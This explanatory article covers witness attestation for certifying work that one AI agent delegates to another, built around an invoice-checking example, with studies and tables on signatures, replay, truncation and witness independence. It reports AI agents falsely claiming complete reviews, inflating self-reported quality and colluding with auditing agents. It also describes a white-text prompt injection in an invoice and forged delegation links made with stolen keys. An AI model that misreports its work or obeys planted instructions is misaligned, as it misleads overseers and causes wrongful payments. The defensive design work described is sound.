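# Witness attestation in multi-agent AI delegation: independent certification, its single point of failure, and the cost of several witnesses

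## What is witness attestation, and why would delegated AI work need it?

Witness attestation is a method of certifying work that one AI agent does for another. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps towards a goal, acts through software tools and adjusts to the results. When one agent (the delegator) hands a task to another (the delegate), a third party (the witness) signs a statement about the output, called the attestation. The relying party is whoever checks the attestation and acts on it. The term "witness attestation" has no standard definition. It covers a family of designs, most of them in preprints from 2026, which borrow from older systems such as the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. As in those older systems, if an attacker takes over the only witness, everything it certified comes into doubt.

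Suppose company A has 200 supplier invoices waiting for payment. Its agent asks company B's agent to compare each invoice with the matching purchase order and mark it as payable or not. B's agent sends back a file of 200 verdicts, and a payment agent at company C will transfer money based on that file.

C has little besides the file, so it cannot tell whether the file came from B's agent or an impostor. Someone may also have altered it in transit, for instance by changing one verdict from "do not pay" to "pay". Even if the file is genuine and intact, the verdicts may be wrong because B's agent misread a purchase order or never opened it.

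The problem is milder inside a single company, which can open every log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. An organisation that governs all the agents can oversee the whole system. When several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, none of them can oversee all of it, and misaligned incentives cause new failures. A, B and C are separate organisations that share, at best, an agreed set of rules.

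### What a signature settles

Standard cryptography can show who sent the file and whether it changed on the way. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The signer computes the signature from the message with a secret private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message.

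A nonce and an expiry guard against reuse of the statement. A nonce is a number meant to occur only once, so a recipient that sees it a second time can refuse the copy. An expiry is a time after which recipients should refuse the statement. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists two alternatives to the nonce from RFC 9334, an internet standards document: timestamps from synchronised clocks and identifiers for the current time period.

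*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that combines these parts. The deployer, the organisation that runs an agent and holds its signing key, signs a record containing the output's hash, a nonce and an expiry time. The recipient's software looks up the deployer's public key in a trusted registry, verifies the signature and recomputes the hash of the bytes it received. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) adds an identifier for the specific request to the signed statement, so nobody can attach last month's clean result to this month's invoices.

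If B signs its file this way and keeps its private key safe, C knows that the verdicts came from B and arrived unaltered, but not whether they are right. The prototype's designers likewise say that its checks establish integrity and origin, but not that the content is safe or complies with policy.

### The delegate's own word

To close that gap, C can accept B's own report, rely on mutual attestation (the two agents prove facts about themselves to each other), consult B's reputation, inspect the result, demand a cryptographic proof, or turn to a witness. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu, 2025) uses a slightly different list that includes stake (money the delegate forfeits for bad conduct) and constraint (a limit on what the delegate can do). Both can reduce the harm from a bad delegate, but C could not use either to check whether this file is right.

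Self-report requires no extra work, but the results from the study closest to the invoice job are discouraging. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by that lenient rule, 67.9% of runs left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Runs that falsely claimed completeness missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that covered every file.

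Delegating parts of the job to subagents improved coverage but not disclosure. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate, the models still failed to disclose that the review was incomplete in between 83% and 100% of incomplete reviews. The exact rates should not be applied to invoices, because the researchers used only five scenarios and made them demanding after simpler file collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

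A report can also rest on real checks and still be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes a database task in which the agent announced "All tasks complete" after two relevant tests had passed, but its code skipped the required indexes whenever the table's keys already had a certain form. B's agent could similarly check every invoice total, never look for duplicates, and report the job complete. B's signature on that report would still be valid.

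Self-description can do damage before any work begins, when a delegator chooses among delegates. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten delegates with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. Three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put their claims at the top of the list. Each task came back with the delegate's true quality plus a little random noise. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules for choosing a delegate:

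| Rule | Mean output quality | Tasks that went to an inflating delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest self-claimed score | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 | 0% |

In the bottom row, "attested" means that the simulation's task-assigning program knew each delegate's true quality, so 0.95 is the result with a faultless witness. Prakash acknowledges that the paper supplies no concrete infrastructure for attestation. The headline effect size for attested choice (d = 9.51, the gap between two means in units of standard deviation) looks wrong as a comparison with random choice, since the reported means and deviations give about 2.2.

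The paradox is also less dependable than the abstract's word "reliably" suggests. Prakash tested 36 combinations of the share of dishonest delegates, the size of their exaggeration and the size of the pool. Choosing delegates by their self-claims did worse than choosing at random in ten of them. Those ten cluster where at least 30% of delegates inflated their scores by a medium or large margin.

A small trial with real models compared Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a second Haiku on ten reasoning tasks. The second Haiku was instructed to answer in one or two sentences, but claimed the highest score. Choosing delegates by their own claims earned 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random and choosing by attestation both earned 9.30. Sonnet was both a contestant and the judge. The case against unverified claims still holds, but it is weaker than the abstract suggests. It also concerns a delegate's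 general ability, whereas C is concerned with a single file, which even an excellent delegate can get wrong.

### Mutual attestation and reputation

In mutual attestation, two agents prove to each other who they are, and possibly what code they run, before they exchange any work. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol suite that uses mutual attestation for authentication. They argue that the encryption protecting ordinary web traffic does not tell a recipient who built an agent or what code it runs. Their paper presents a design and leaves benchmarks to later publications. Even a flawless exchange would barely help C, because A would know that it had dealt with B's genuine agent, but that agent could still have skipped invoices.

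ERC-8004, a blockchain protocol on which agents register and clients rate them, has been a large public trial of reputation. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the ratings on three networks up to 13 May 2026. They flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the network, as Sybils, which are coordinated accounts posing as separate people. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was about five cents on the most expensive network and under half a cent on the other two. ERC-8004 also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, which is much closer to witness attestation, but Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of it.

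Even a better-run rating system would cover only an agent's past work. An agent can also build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*.

### Checking the result itself

Tomašev and his co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, sort the verification of a finished task into four categories:

- **Direct inspection** suits a delegator with the ability, tools and authority to evaluate the outcome. Program code that comes with tests is the standard case.
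- **Third-party audit** takes over where the delegator lacks the expertise, or the permission to see the material, and no tool will do. The auditor may be a specialised agent, a certified human expert or a panel.
- **Cryptographic proof** lets the delegate show mathematically that a specific program turned a given input into a given output, without necessarily revealing the input.
- **Game-theoretic consensus** sets several agents to judge the result and pays those who side with the majority.

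For C, direct inspection means doing B's job again, with purchase orders that A may not want to share. A cryptographic proof could cover the arithmetic on each invoice. It could not decide whether a line reading "consulting, March" matches the order, unless the parties first agreed on a program that decides such things. Consensus brings in several judges and the question of whether they err together. A third-party audit fits C's position best, and a witness is a third-party auditor that signs what it found. The choice turns on circumstances, though, and small changes to the invoice job would change it:

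| Circumstance | Sensible method |
|---|---|
| The sums are small and A can reverse a wrong payment | B's own report |
| A fears sending its invoices to an impostor | Mutual attestation |
| A is drawing up a shortlist of possible delegates | Reputation, if ratings are tied to real transactions |
| C may see the purchase orders and can repeat the comparison cheaply | Direct inspection |
| The check is pure calculation on confidential figures | Cryptographic proof |
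| C cannot see the documents, the sums are large, and an auditor will ask questions later | A witness |

The possibility that someone will later question the work is a strong reason to use an outside witness. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that a vendor's customer who asks whether a system really did something should be able to verify the answer without relying on the vendor's own systems, because otherwise the customer has to trust the party being questioned. The paper also warns that a set of records can be incomplete even if each one verifies. If C receives 140 valid attestations for single invoices, it still has to notice that 60 are missing.

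A witness can record an interaction or judge its output. A recording witness states only what was sent, by whom and when. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that every service an agent contacts sign a receipt for the interaction it observed, arguing that a record is credible when its author was present at the event and separate from the agent. If an outside firm hosted A's purchase orders, its server could sign a receipt each time B's agent fetched one. Missing receipts would expose the kind of overclaiming that Smyth and colleagues measured, but the receipts would not show that B's agent compared anything. A judging witness states that the output is correct or meets a specification, so it needs some way to check. Either kind is useful only to the extent that it is independent of A and B, which depends largely on who controls and pays it.

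### Checking along a chain

A delegate may in turn delegate part of its work. Suppose B passes the foreign-currency invoices to a specialist, company D. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each company verify the work of the company it hired. B verifies D's work and obtains a signed attestation from D, then merges D's results into its own file and sends A the file with the chain of attestations. A verifies the work B did itself and examines the attestation B passed on to check that B properly verified D's work. Liability follows the same contracts. If D's error costs A money, A holds B responsible even though B subcontracted the work, and B seeks recourse from D.

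Under this scheme, A doesn't have to audit companies it has never dealt with. But A's confidence in D's work depends on B's skill and honesty as a checker, and B has a financial incentive to approve the work. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this problem in their discussion of monitoring and suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring process. C is in a weaker position than A because it has no contract with B or D, and every signature it receives comes from a company with a stake in the result. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test any of this.

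### Permission to act is a separate matter

Much of the published work on verifiable delegation concerns whether an agent had permission to act, and who gave it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a token that travels with a task. Its first block sets out the permitted tools, a spending limit and an expiry. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed block that can narrow those permissions but not widen them. In tests, AIP's software rejected all 600 attempted attacks, including calls to an email tool by an agent that only had permission to search. The token cannot prevent an agent from misusing a tool it has permission to use.

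*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) records which human authorised a task and every handover since, in a form that any recipient can verify offline. Dalugoda states that HDP does not protect the semantic correctness of actions. An agent can enter a misleading summary of its actions in the record and still pass every check. Even this limited verification is rare in deployed products. Dalugoda cites a 2025 survey of 30 agent systems in which only one signed its requests cryptographically.

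A perfect permission record for the invoice job would show that A allowed B's agent to read 200 invoices and the matching purchase orders before Friday, but the record would be the same if the agent had read only 140 of the invoices. In AIP, the delegate may add a completion block with a hash of the result when the work ends. Prakash classes such blocks as "self-reported claims" unless someone else adds a signature. The delegator can verify the result and countersign, or an external verifier can sign as a witness.

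## How does a witness certify an output?

In the invoice job, the witness could be a fourth company, W, which signs a statement about B's work before C pays anyone. The published designs share many steps, some of which are older than AI agents. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies how a trusted service can sign proof that a document existed before a given time. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol, applies similar methods to records of what AI systems decide and do.

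### Step by step

Suppose B returns its 200 verdicts in ten files of 20. Certification could then run as follows:

1. C decides to accept W as a witness and stores W's public key, which it obtains from a source that B does not control.
2. A gives the job a task identifier and C issues a nonce. A sends both to B with the invoices.
3. B finishes a file, signs it and submits it to W with the task identifier and the nonce. W checks B's signature to confirm who sent the file.
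4. W computes the file's hash.
5. W fills in a record and signs it. The signed record is the attestation.
6. B sends C the file and the attestation. Alternatively, W sends the attestation straight to C.
7. C checks the attestation and recomputes the hash before it pays.

In step 3, B could submit only the hash and keep the file to itself. Time-stamping services work this way. Adams and colleagues require the service to stamp only a hash and forbid it to examine the hash beyond checking its length. They also forbid it to name the requester in the statement it signs, so C could not learn from an ordinary time stamp that the file came from B.

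A hash hides the file only if outsiders cannot guess the contents. If W attested each verdict separately and the only possible outputs were "pay" and "do not pay", anyone could hash both and see which matched. Abak warns of this kind of guessing attack.

W's record for the seventh file might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Record type | Receipt: "W received this file from B" | Passing off a receipt as a finding that the verdicts are right |
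| Witness and key | W, key 3 | Signing by an impostor |
| Delegate | B | Presenting another company's file as B's |
| Task identifier | INV-0412 | Reusing the attestation for another task |
| Nonce | 7f3a91c2 | Replaying an old attestation |
| Output hash | 9b41e07d… | Substituting a different file |
| Position | File 7 of 10 | Truncation, which means dropping files from the end |
| Hash of the previous record | c25f8810… | Removing or reordering files in the middle |
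| Time and expiry | Signed 14:05, valid until 18:00 | Using the attestation too late |
| Signature | Covers every field above | Altering any field |

Truncation needs its own defence because checking the links between records cannot detect it. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so if someone removed file 4, the hash in file 5 would not match file 3. But if someone drops files 8 to 10, the first seven still fit together. The signed total of ten exposes the loss. An agent that runs for weeks may not know its total in advance, so in AIREP a witness signs a separate statement about the latest record. It contains the chain's identifier, the latest record's number and hash, the length of the chain and the time. A chain that stops short of that record is incomplete. C also has to check the time, because someone could give C an old statement with an old, shorter chain.

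W and C must also agree on which bytes W signs. Suppose W's record is in JSON, a common text format for data, and contains the field "verdict" twice, first with "pay" and then with "do not pay". Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so W and C could read opposite verdicts under one valid signature. AIREP avoids this by rejecting any record with a repeated field name. It also adds a tag for the record's type to the data before hashing and signing, so that nobody can present a signature on one type of record as a signature on another. An outside developer who wrote software for an earlier version of AIREP found more than one plausible reading of which bytes to sign, and the reference software rejected the alternatives.

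### What the relying party checks

C should pay only if it can answer yes to all of these questions:

- Has C accepted this key for W, and is the key still valid?
- Does the signature fit the whole record?
- Do the task identifier and nonce belong to this job, and is this the first time C has received file 7?
- Is the attestation still within its expiry time?
- Does the hash in the record match the hash of the file that C received?
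- Does C have all ten files, and do the links between their records hold?
- Is the statement of a type that justifies payment?

C has to use its own settings to decide which keys to trust, because an impostor can put its own public key in a record and sign with the matching private key. AIREP therefore gives no credit for a key supplied in the record. SLSA's *Verification Summary*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, adds that a recipient should accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. If C trusts a key for one witness, it should not accept a signature made with that key as another witness's.

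An attacker who cannot forge an attestation may delete it instead. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a test of the researchers' checking software with receipts set as either optional or required. The software accepted 100 bundles of evidence with a missing receipt when receipts were optional, and none when they were required. C therefore has to refuse any file that arrives without an attestation.

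A check that C could not run is another possible loophole. For example, if C cannot reach the list of revoked keys, it cannot confirm that W's key is still valid. AIREP reports a failed check separately from one that lacked the necessary information, and counts neither as a pass. This distinction caused the only disagreement when an outside company tested its own AIREP checker on 18 cases. In one case the signer's key had been revoked, so the company's software never evaluated the signature, but the answer sheet listed the signature as valid. Abak attributes the mismatch to a mistake in the answer sheet. The test was not blind, because the company received the expected answers with the cases.

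Replay protection also depends on which nonces C has recorded. In the prototype described in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, by Liu and Yu, the signer chooses the nonce, and each verifier can keep a list of the nonces it has seen, but verifiers do not share their lists. If C ran two payment servers with separate lists, an attacker could present the same attestation to both and trigger the same payment twice.

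If a service between B and C converts the file to another format, the hash no longer matches and C has to reject a file that may be sound. *AEX* (2026), a design for language-model services whose output passes through intermediaries, has each intermediary sign a receipt linking the output it received to the output it passed on. C could then trace the delivered file back to the original without seeing the versions in between. The receipts would show who changed the file, but C would still have to trust that the changes were harmless.

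### Recording and judging

W's sample record is a recording attestation. W stated only that B sent the file, so the record would pass every technical check even if all 20 verdicts in the file were wrong.

The file could be wrong because B's agent made a mistake or because someone attacked it. Suppose a supplier uses white text to hide an instruction in an invoice for any AI system reading it to mark the invoice as payable. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that an agent reads. B's agent follows the instruction, B submits the file, and W truthfully attests that it received the file from B.

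Abak separates four kinds of evidence: that someone made a decision, that an instruction was sent or arrived, that someone carried it out, and that the intended effect followed. None of them implies the next, so a record of events can prove less than it seems to. C's payment agent can report that it sent a payment instruction, but only the bank can report that it received one. Comparing records is still useful, because if the hash of the payment that C authorised differs from the hash of the payment that the bank reports making, someone changed the payment in between.

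To certify that the verdicts are right, W has to act as a judging witness and open the invoices and purchase orders. A might allow this even if it refuses to show the documents to C. SLSA's verification summary is meant for a similar situation in software, where a recipient relies on a verifier's decision without seeing all the evidence and the producer keeps its process confidential. The summary identifies the verifier, the item checked, the time of the check, the policy applied and the result, which is either "PASSED" or "FAILED". It can also list the evidence the verifier used, with a hash of each piece.

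The policy is as important as the result. Suppose W's policy is to check 20 of the 200 verdicts at random and pass the work if it finds no errors. If five verdicts are wrong, the chance that W's sample misses all five is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 0.59.

These figures are invented, but they show that an honest and competent witness can issue a "PASSED" even when several payments are wrong. C has to know whether W checked every verdict or a sample. The record should also include a hash of the policy's text, so an auditor can later tell which version W applied. SLSA's format has a field for this. AIREP can record the basis for a decision but does not require a copy of the exact policy in force at the time.

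Judging also makes the delivery route in step 6 more important. If B receives the result first, it can discard a "FAILED" and resubmit the same work so that a different sample might pass. With the figures above, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one pass from 59% to 83%. W could prevent this by sending every result directly to C, or by disclosing the earlier result whenever it judges the same task again.

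### Where the signer sits

W sees only what B submits, so it cannot tell whether B's agent opened all 200 purchase orders. Several designs put the signer closer to the work.

Liu and Yu put the witness in the deployer's runtime, the software that runs the agent and releases its output. The runtime, not the agent, holds the signing key and fills in the record. A prompt injection that takes over the agent can therefore corrupt the output but cannot forge the record of what the runtime released.

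This separates the signer from the agent but not from B. Liu and Yu's design assumes that the runtime is honest, that its key is secret, that the registry admits only authorised deployers and that the verifier's software works. But B controls the runtime and could make it sign a false record. Because the runtime belongs to the delegate's side, it is not a witness under the definition used here. C receives a record that B's agent cannot tamper with, but C must still trust B.

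*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) also uses the runtime as the signer. Whenever the agent uses a tool, such as an email search, the runtime performs the call and issues a receipt with hashes of the input and output. If the agent mentions a search that has no receipt, the runtime can detect that the agent invented it. The receipts use HMAC, in which the same secret key creates and checks the signature. B can use them to catch its own agent's fabrications, but they are a poor fit for C because C would need B's secret key to check them and could use that key to forge receipts.

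*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, asks the user, the agent and each outside service to record their own behaviour. The draft keeps the store of records logically separate from the agent, on the grounds that an agent's own records cannot settle a dispute with a third party. It also allows each agent to run its own store, but acknowledges that this requires more trust in whoever operates the agent.

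#### The service that receives the call

In *Notarized Agents*, the service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call. If an outside firm hosted A's purchase orders, B's agent would request an order under the paper's protocol, Sello, by presenting an access token, a signed file that shows it has permission. The host would check the token, supply the order and write a receipt containing the request type, hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time. It would then encrypt the receipt, sign it and publish it in a public log.

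The host encrypts the receipt with a public key from the token. The token's issuer has signed it, so B's agent cannot replace the key. If A issued the token and put its own key there, A could later search the log for the token's hash, check each signature and decrypt the receipts. C could not read them without A's help. The paper sketches an extension that would encrypt each receipt for a second reader, such as a regulator, and the same method could give C access.

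Sello also guards against backdating. Someone who steals the host's signing key can put any time on a forged receipt, including one before the theft. So when Sello checks whether a revoked key was still valid, it uses the time the log added the receipt and ignores the time written in the receipt. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

The protocol has several gaps:

- An agent that makes no calls leaves no receipts, and neither does one that works from a copy it saved earlier. The absence of a receipt is a warning sign, but it does not prove that B's agent skipped an invoice.
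- The log's operator might withhold some of the receipts without A noticing.
- A host that colludes with B can sign receipts for requests that never happened.
- A dishonest host can sign the same event again as a new receipt. Sello merges receipts with matching details, including the time to the nearest second, but the host supplies that time and could change it.

The largest obstacle is adoption, which the paper puts at zero because services have no reason yet to issue receipts. Computing time is not the obstacle, since creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to send it to a real log.

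#### Fixed observation points

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes watching an agent system at five points: when an agent calls a language model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. An agent can do very little without passing one of them. The witness at each point is a program outside the agents' control, with its signing key in protected hardware.

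This would reveal much more about the invoice job. Records of model calls could show that the text of invoices 141 to 200 never reached a model. Records of tool calls would show which purchase orders the agent fetched, and a delegation record would show that B had passed the foreign-currency invoices to D. None of the five witnesses would check whether a verdict was right.

Each witness numbers its entries in sequence, so a missing entry leaves a gap. The gap is visible only once a later entry arrives, so the numbering can't reveal that the last entry is missing, which is the truncation problem again. It also can't reveal activity on a channel that no witness watches. HANSARD therefore requires the deployer to publish a signed list of watched and known unwatched channels before the system starts. An investigator can then tell evidence that someone removed from evidence the system was never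 going to collect.

Sardianos and colleagues also limit the conclusions an investigator may draw. A complete, unaltered record from one witness supports only a description of what that witness recorded. To claim that an action caused harm, the investigator must also replay the events without that action. Naming a responsible party requires corroboration from independent witnesses in separate organisations. These limits are sensible, but HANSARD's designers have not built the architecture, and they leave open whether anyone could afford to run all five observation points at full scale.

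### Forged links in a delegation chain

When B passes the foreign-currency invoices to D, C also needs to know who delegated to whom. Suppose a thief steals D's signing key and writes a record claiming that A hired D directly. The false record would hide B's role and could make A responsible for D's work. Liu and Yu compare three ways to link the records of a delegator (the parent) and its delegate (the child):

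- **Signed list.** The child puts a hash of the parent's record in its own record and signs it.
- **Merkle chain.** The child includes a single hash computed from all the records in the chain so far, and signs that. This can make it cheaper to prove that one particular record belongs to the chain.
- **Co-signed graph.** When the parent and child belong to different deployers, both sign the same statement, which contains a hash of the parent's record and the contents of the child's record.

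The thief can defeat the signed list and the Merkle chain because neither needs anything secret from A. Anyone who can see A's record can compute its hash, and the thief has D's key to sign the result. The co-signed graph also needs A's signature on this particular link, which the thief cannot produce.

Liu and Yu give a short proof of this. An attacker can make the graph's verifier accept a link the parent never approved only by forging the parent's signature or finding two records with the same hash. If the signature scheme and hash function are sound, the chance of either is negligible. An attacker with the child's key succeeds every time against the other two designs.

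| Keys the attacker holds | Attempted forgery | Signed list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's | Claim another deployer as the parent | Accepted | Rejected |
| The parent's | Rewrite the parent's record after the child has linked to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One deployer's | Rewrite that deployer's own records at the end of the chain | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both the parent's and the child's | Invent a link between them | Accepted | Accepted |

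As the last row shows, the graph gives no protection if a thief steals both keys or if two dishonest deployers cooperate. It also requires the parent, A, to be online. The extra signature takes only milliseconds, but the delegation fails if A refuses to sign or does not respond in time. A is a party to the delegation, so its signature does not make it a witness.

Liu and Yu also tampered with delegation records in 27,000 tests, and their software rejected every invalid chain. They inserted records with no genuine parent, removed a record from the middle of a chain and joined the ends, moved records between chains, altered a parent's record after a child had linked to it, and created more children than the parent's policy allowed. They ran each of these five attacks 1,000 times on each of the three designs, for a total of 15,000 trials. The other 12,000 trials repeated the first four attacks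 with the output checks switched on.

That perfect score is evidence about the software rather than the designs. Liu and Yu chose the attacks in advance and gave the attacker no stolen keys. Under those conditions, a correct program has to reject every tampered chain unless the underlying cryptography fails, so an accepted chain would almost certainly have meant that a check was missing or faulty. The tests also cannot rank the designs, because all three rejected every tampered chain, including the two that accept a forged parent once a thief has the child's key. The reported upper limit of 0.38% for the acceptance rate in each group of 1,000 trials applies only to the kinds of tampering tested.

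The designs did differ when the researchers used a stolen child key. They ran a small workflow on one computer, with a parent, a child agent and a tool server as separate programs, and tried to claim a parent using only the child's key. The verifier accepted the claim with the signed list and rejected it with the co-signed graph. The researchers designed the test to demonstrate a result they had already proved, and all three programs were their own.

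## What makes a witness independent?

B could register a subsidiary, W, give it a signing key and have it attest to every file. All of C's technical checks would pass, but the attestations would give C no more assurance than B's own claims.

In AIREP, Abak sets a minimum rule for witness independence. The producer of a record and its witness must have different public keys and distinct identities that the verifier has accepted. The verifier's policy must also explicitly accept the witness as independent of the producer. Different keys are not enough, because one company can hold many. Software can compare identities and keys, but the verifier still has to decide whether the witness is independent, and AIREP offers no criteria for that decision. Abak also warns that a witness can satisfy the rule and still be dishonest.

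### Control, components and incentives

Condrey (2026), in *Witnessd*, supplies some criteria. Witnessd collects evidence that a person typed a document, so it has nothing to do with AI delegation, but its definition of independence fits any two components. Applied to B and W, it has four conditions:

1. No single party controls both. W fails if B's parent company also owns W.
2. No shared secret opens both. W fails if one administrator's password unlocks both companies' signing keys.
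3. No common vulnerability affects both. W fails if it runs the same language model as B's agent and one hidden instruction can fool both.
4. Breaking into one does not help an attacker break into the other. W fails if it runs on B's servers.

A witness could meet all four conditions and still depend on B for most of its income. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) covers that gap for software that one AI agent builds and another verifies. It adapts three kinds of independence from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for software verification. Technical independence means the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and it may also use a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's control program cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence means the verifier gains nothing from the builder's success.

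Independence in this sense depends on who controls, pays and hosts the witness and on which components it uses, not on a promise to be impartial. In the invoice job, B submits its own files to W, which comes close to breaching managerial independence. C can limit the problem by choosing the witness and refusing any file without W's attestation, so that B can neither replace W nor skip it.

### Grading a witness from 0 to 3

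A witness either meets these conditions or fails them, but real witnesses differ by degree. One that rents space from the same cloud company as B is more independent than one on B's own server. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade independence on three axes. They write about auditors and the systems they audit, which correspond here to the witness and the delegate:

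| Grade | Control: who runs and pays the witness? | Components: what does it share with the delegate? | Evidence: what does it rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The delegate, reviewing its own work | The same model version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | Ordinary logs, which the agent cannot alter but the operator or model provider can |
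| 2 | A separate organisation that the delegate hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Signed records in an append-only log whose state an outside party also signs |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights | No AI component; it also has its own route to the data, and outsiders can verify its set-up | Records from protected hardware that proves which code produced them |

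In an append-only log, nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. An operator can still log an invented entry, which is why there is a grade 3 for evidence.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A witness graded 3 for control, 0 for components and 0 for evidence, written (3, 0, 0), gets a 0 overall. If either side keeps its model and tools secret, the components grade cannot exceed 1. The evidence grade is that of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. To grade control, C would need contracts and payment records showing who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct the witness.

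Evidence can earn a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that hashed pages at 3,413 public addresses. At 74 of them, the company's program stopped exactly at its size limit of about 8 megabytes, so the hash may have covered only the start of the page. Such a hash can earn a 3 for evidence, so each important record must also state whether the observation finished, which set of items it came from, and what it left out and why.

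### Three candidates for the invoice job

Suppose C wants a witness to certify that the 200 verdicts are right and that B's agent opened every purchase order. Three invented candidates would score as follows:

| Candidate | Control | Components | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's compliance team, which runs a second copy of B's agent and reads B's server logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An audit firm that B hires, with another vendor's model and tools, and signed records in a log that an outside party also signs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
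| A firm that C's insurer appoints and pays, with its own access to the purchase orders and a fixed matching program, but only B's server logs to show what B's agent opened | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The insurer's firm has the strongest mandate and shares the least with B. It still ranks below the firm that B pays, because the insurer's firm relies on server logs that B could have edited.

That weakness affects only one of the two claims. If the insurer's firm certified only the verdicts, its conclusion would no longer depend on B's logs, and its evidence grade would depend on the invoices and purchase orders. If the hosts of those documents signed them and entered their hashes in a log that an outside party also signs, the firm's overall grade would rise to 2. C therefore has to grade a witness separately for each claim the witness makes.

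C should also grade the witness's independence from A. Suppose an employee of A has invented a supplier and wants C to pay it. A witness that A appoints and pays could earn a 3 for independence from B while depending entirely on A.

Sharing a language model with B matters little for a recording witness, because checking a signature and computing a hash require no judgement from a model. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade such fixed programs by whether they share a route to the data. If W read the file through the same faulty connection as B's agent, both could miss the same pages.

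### The procurement case

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to a job much like B's. An agent compares purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts, and flags any mismatch. They consider four faults:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a flag.
- A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with altered payee details.
- An operator rewrites the log of flagged items afterwards.
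- The agent and an auditing agent secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

Suppose an internal audit team runs a second agent from the same model family on the provider's logs. The hidden instruction that misled the first agent is likely to mislead the second, and neither agent can detect that an operator rewrote the log. Now suppose an external firm uses another vendor's model, a fixed matching program and tamper-evident records. The program would catch the duplicate invoice, the records would expose the rewriting, and the model would have a nearly independent chance of detecting the hidden instruction's effect.

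Ghanem and Al-Bander quantify these comparisons for a fault that the agent has already missed. They multiply the chance that a second reviewer catches it by the chance that the audit team then reports it. If the evidence is too weak to reveal the fault, the result is zero.

| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
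| Agent reports on itself | (0, 0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | (1, 0, 1) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family | (2, 0, 2) | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, ordinary logs | (3, 3, 1) | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk uses | (2, 2, 2) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |
| Internal team, separate components | (1, 3, 3) | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
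| External firm, separate components | (2, 3, 3) | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate components | (3, 3, 3) | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |

The 5.9% for the same-family internal audit comes from two assumptions. One is that 90% of a reviewer's misses have a cause it shares with the first agent. The second agent can then catch at most 10% of the faults the first one missed, and the model lowers this to 9.9% because the second agent also makes mistakes of its own. The other assumption is that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, which gives 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%.

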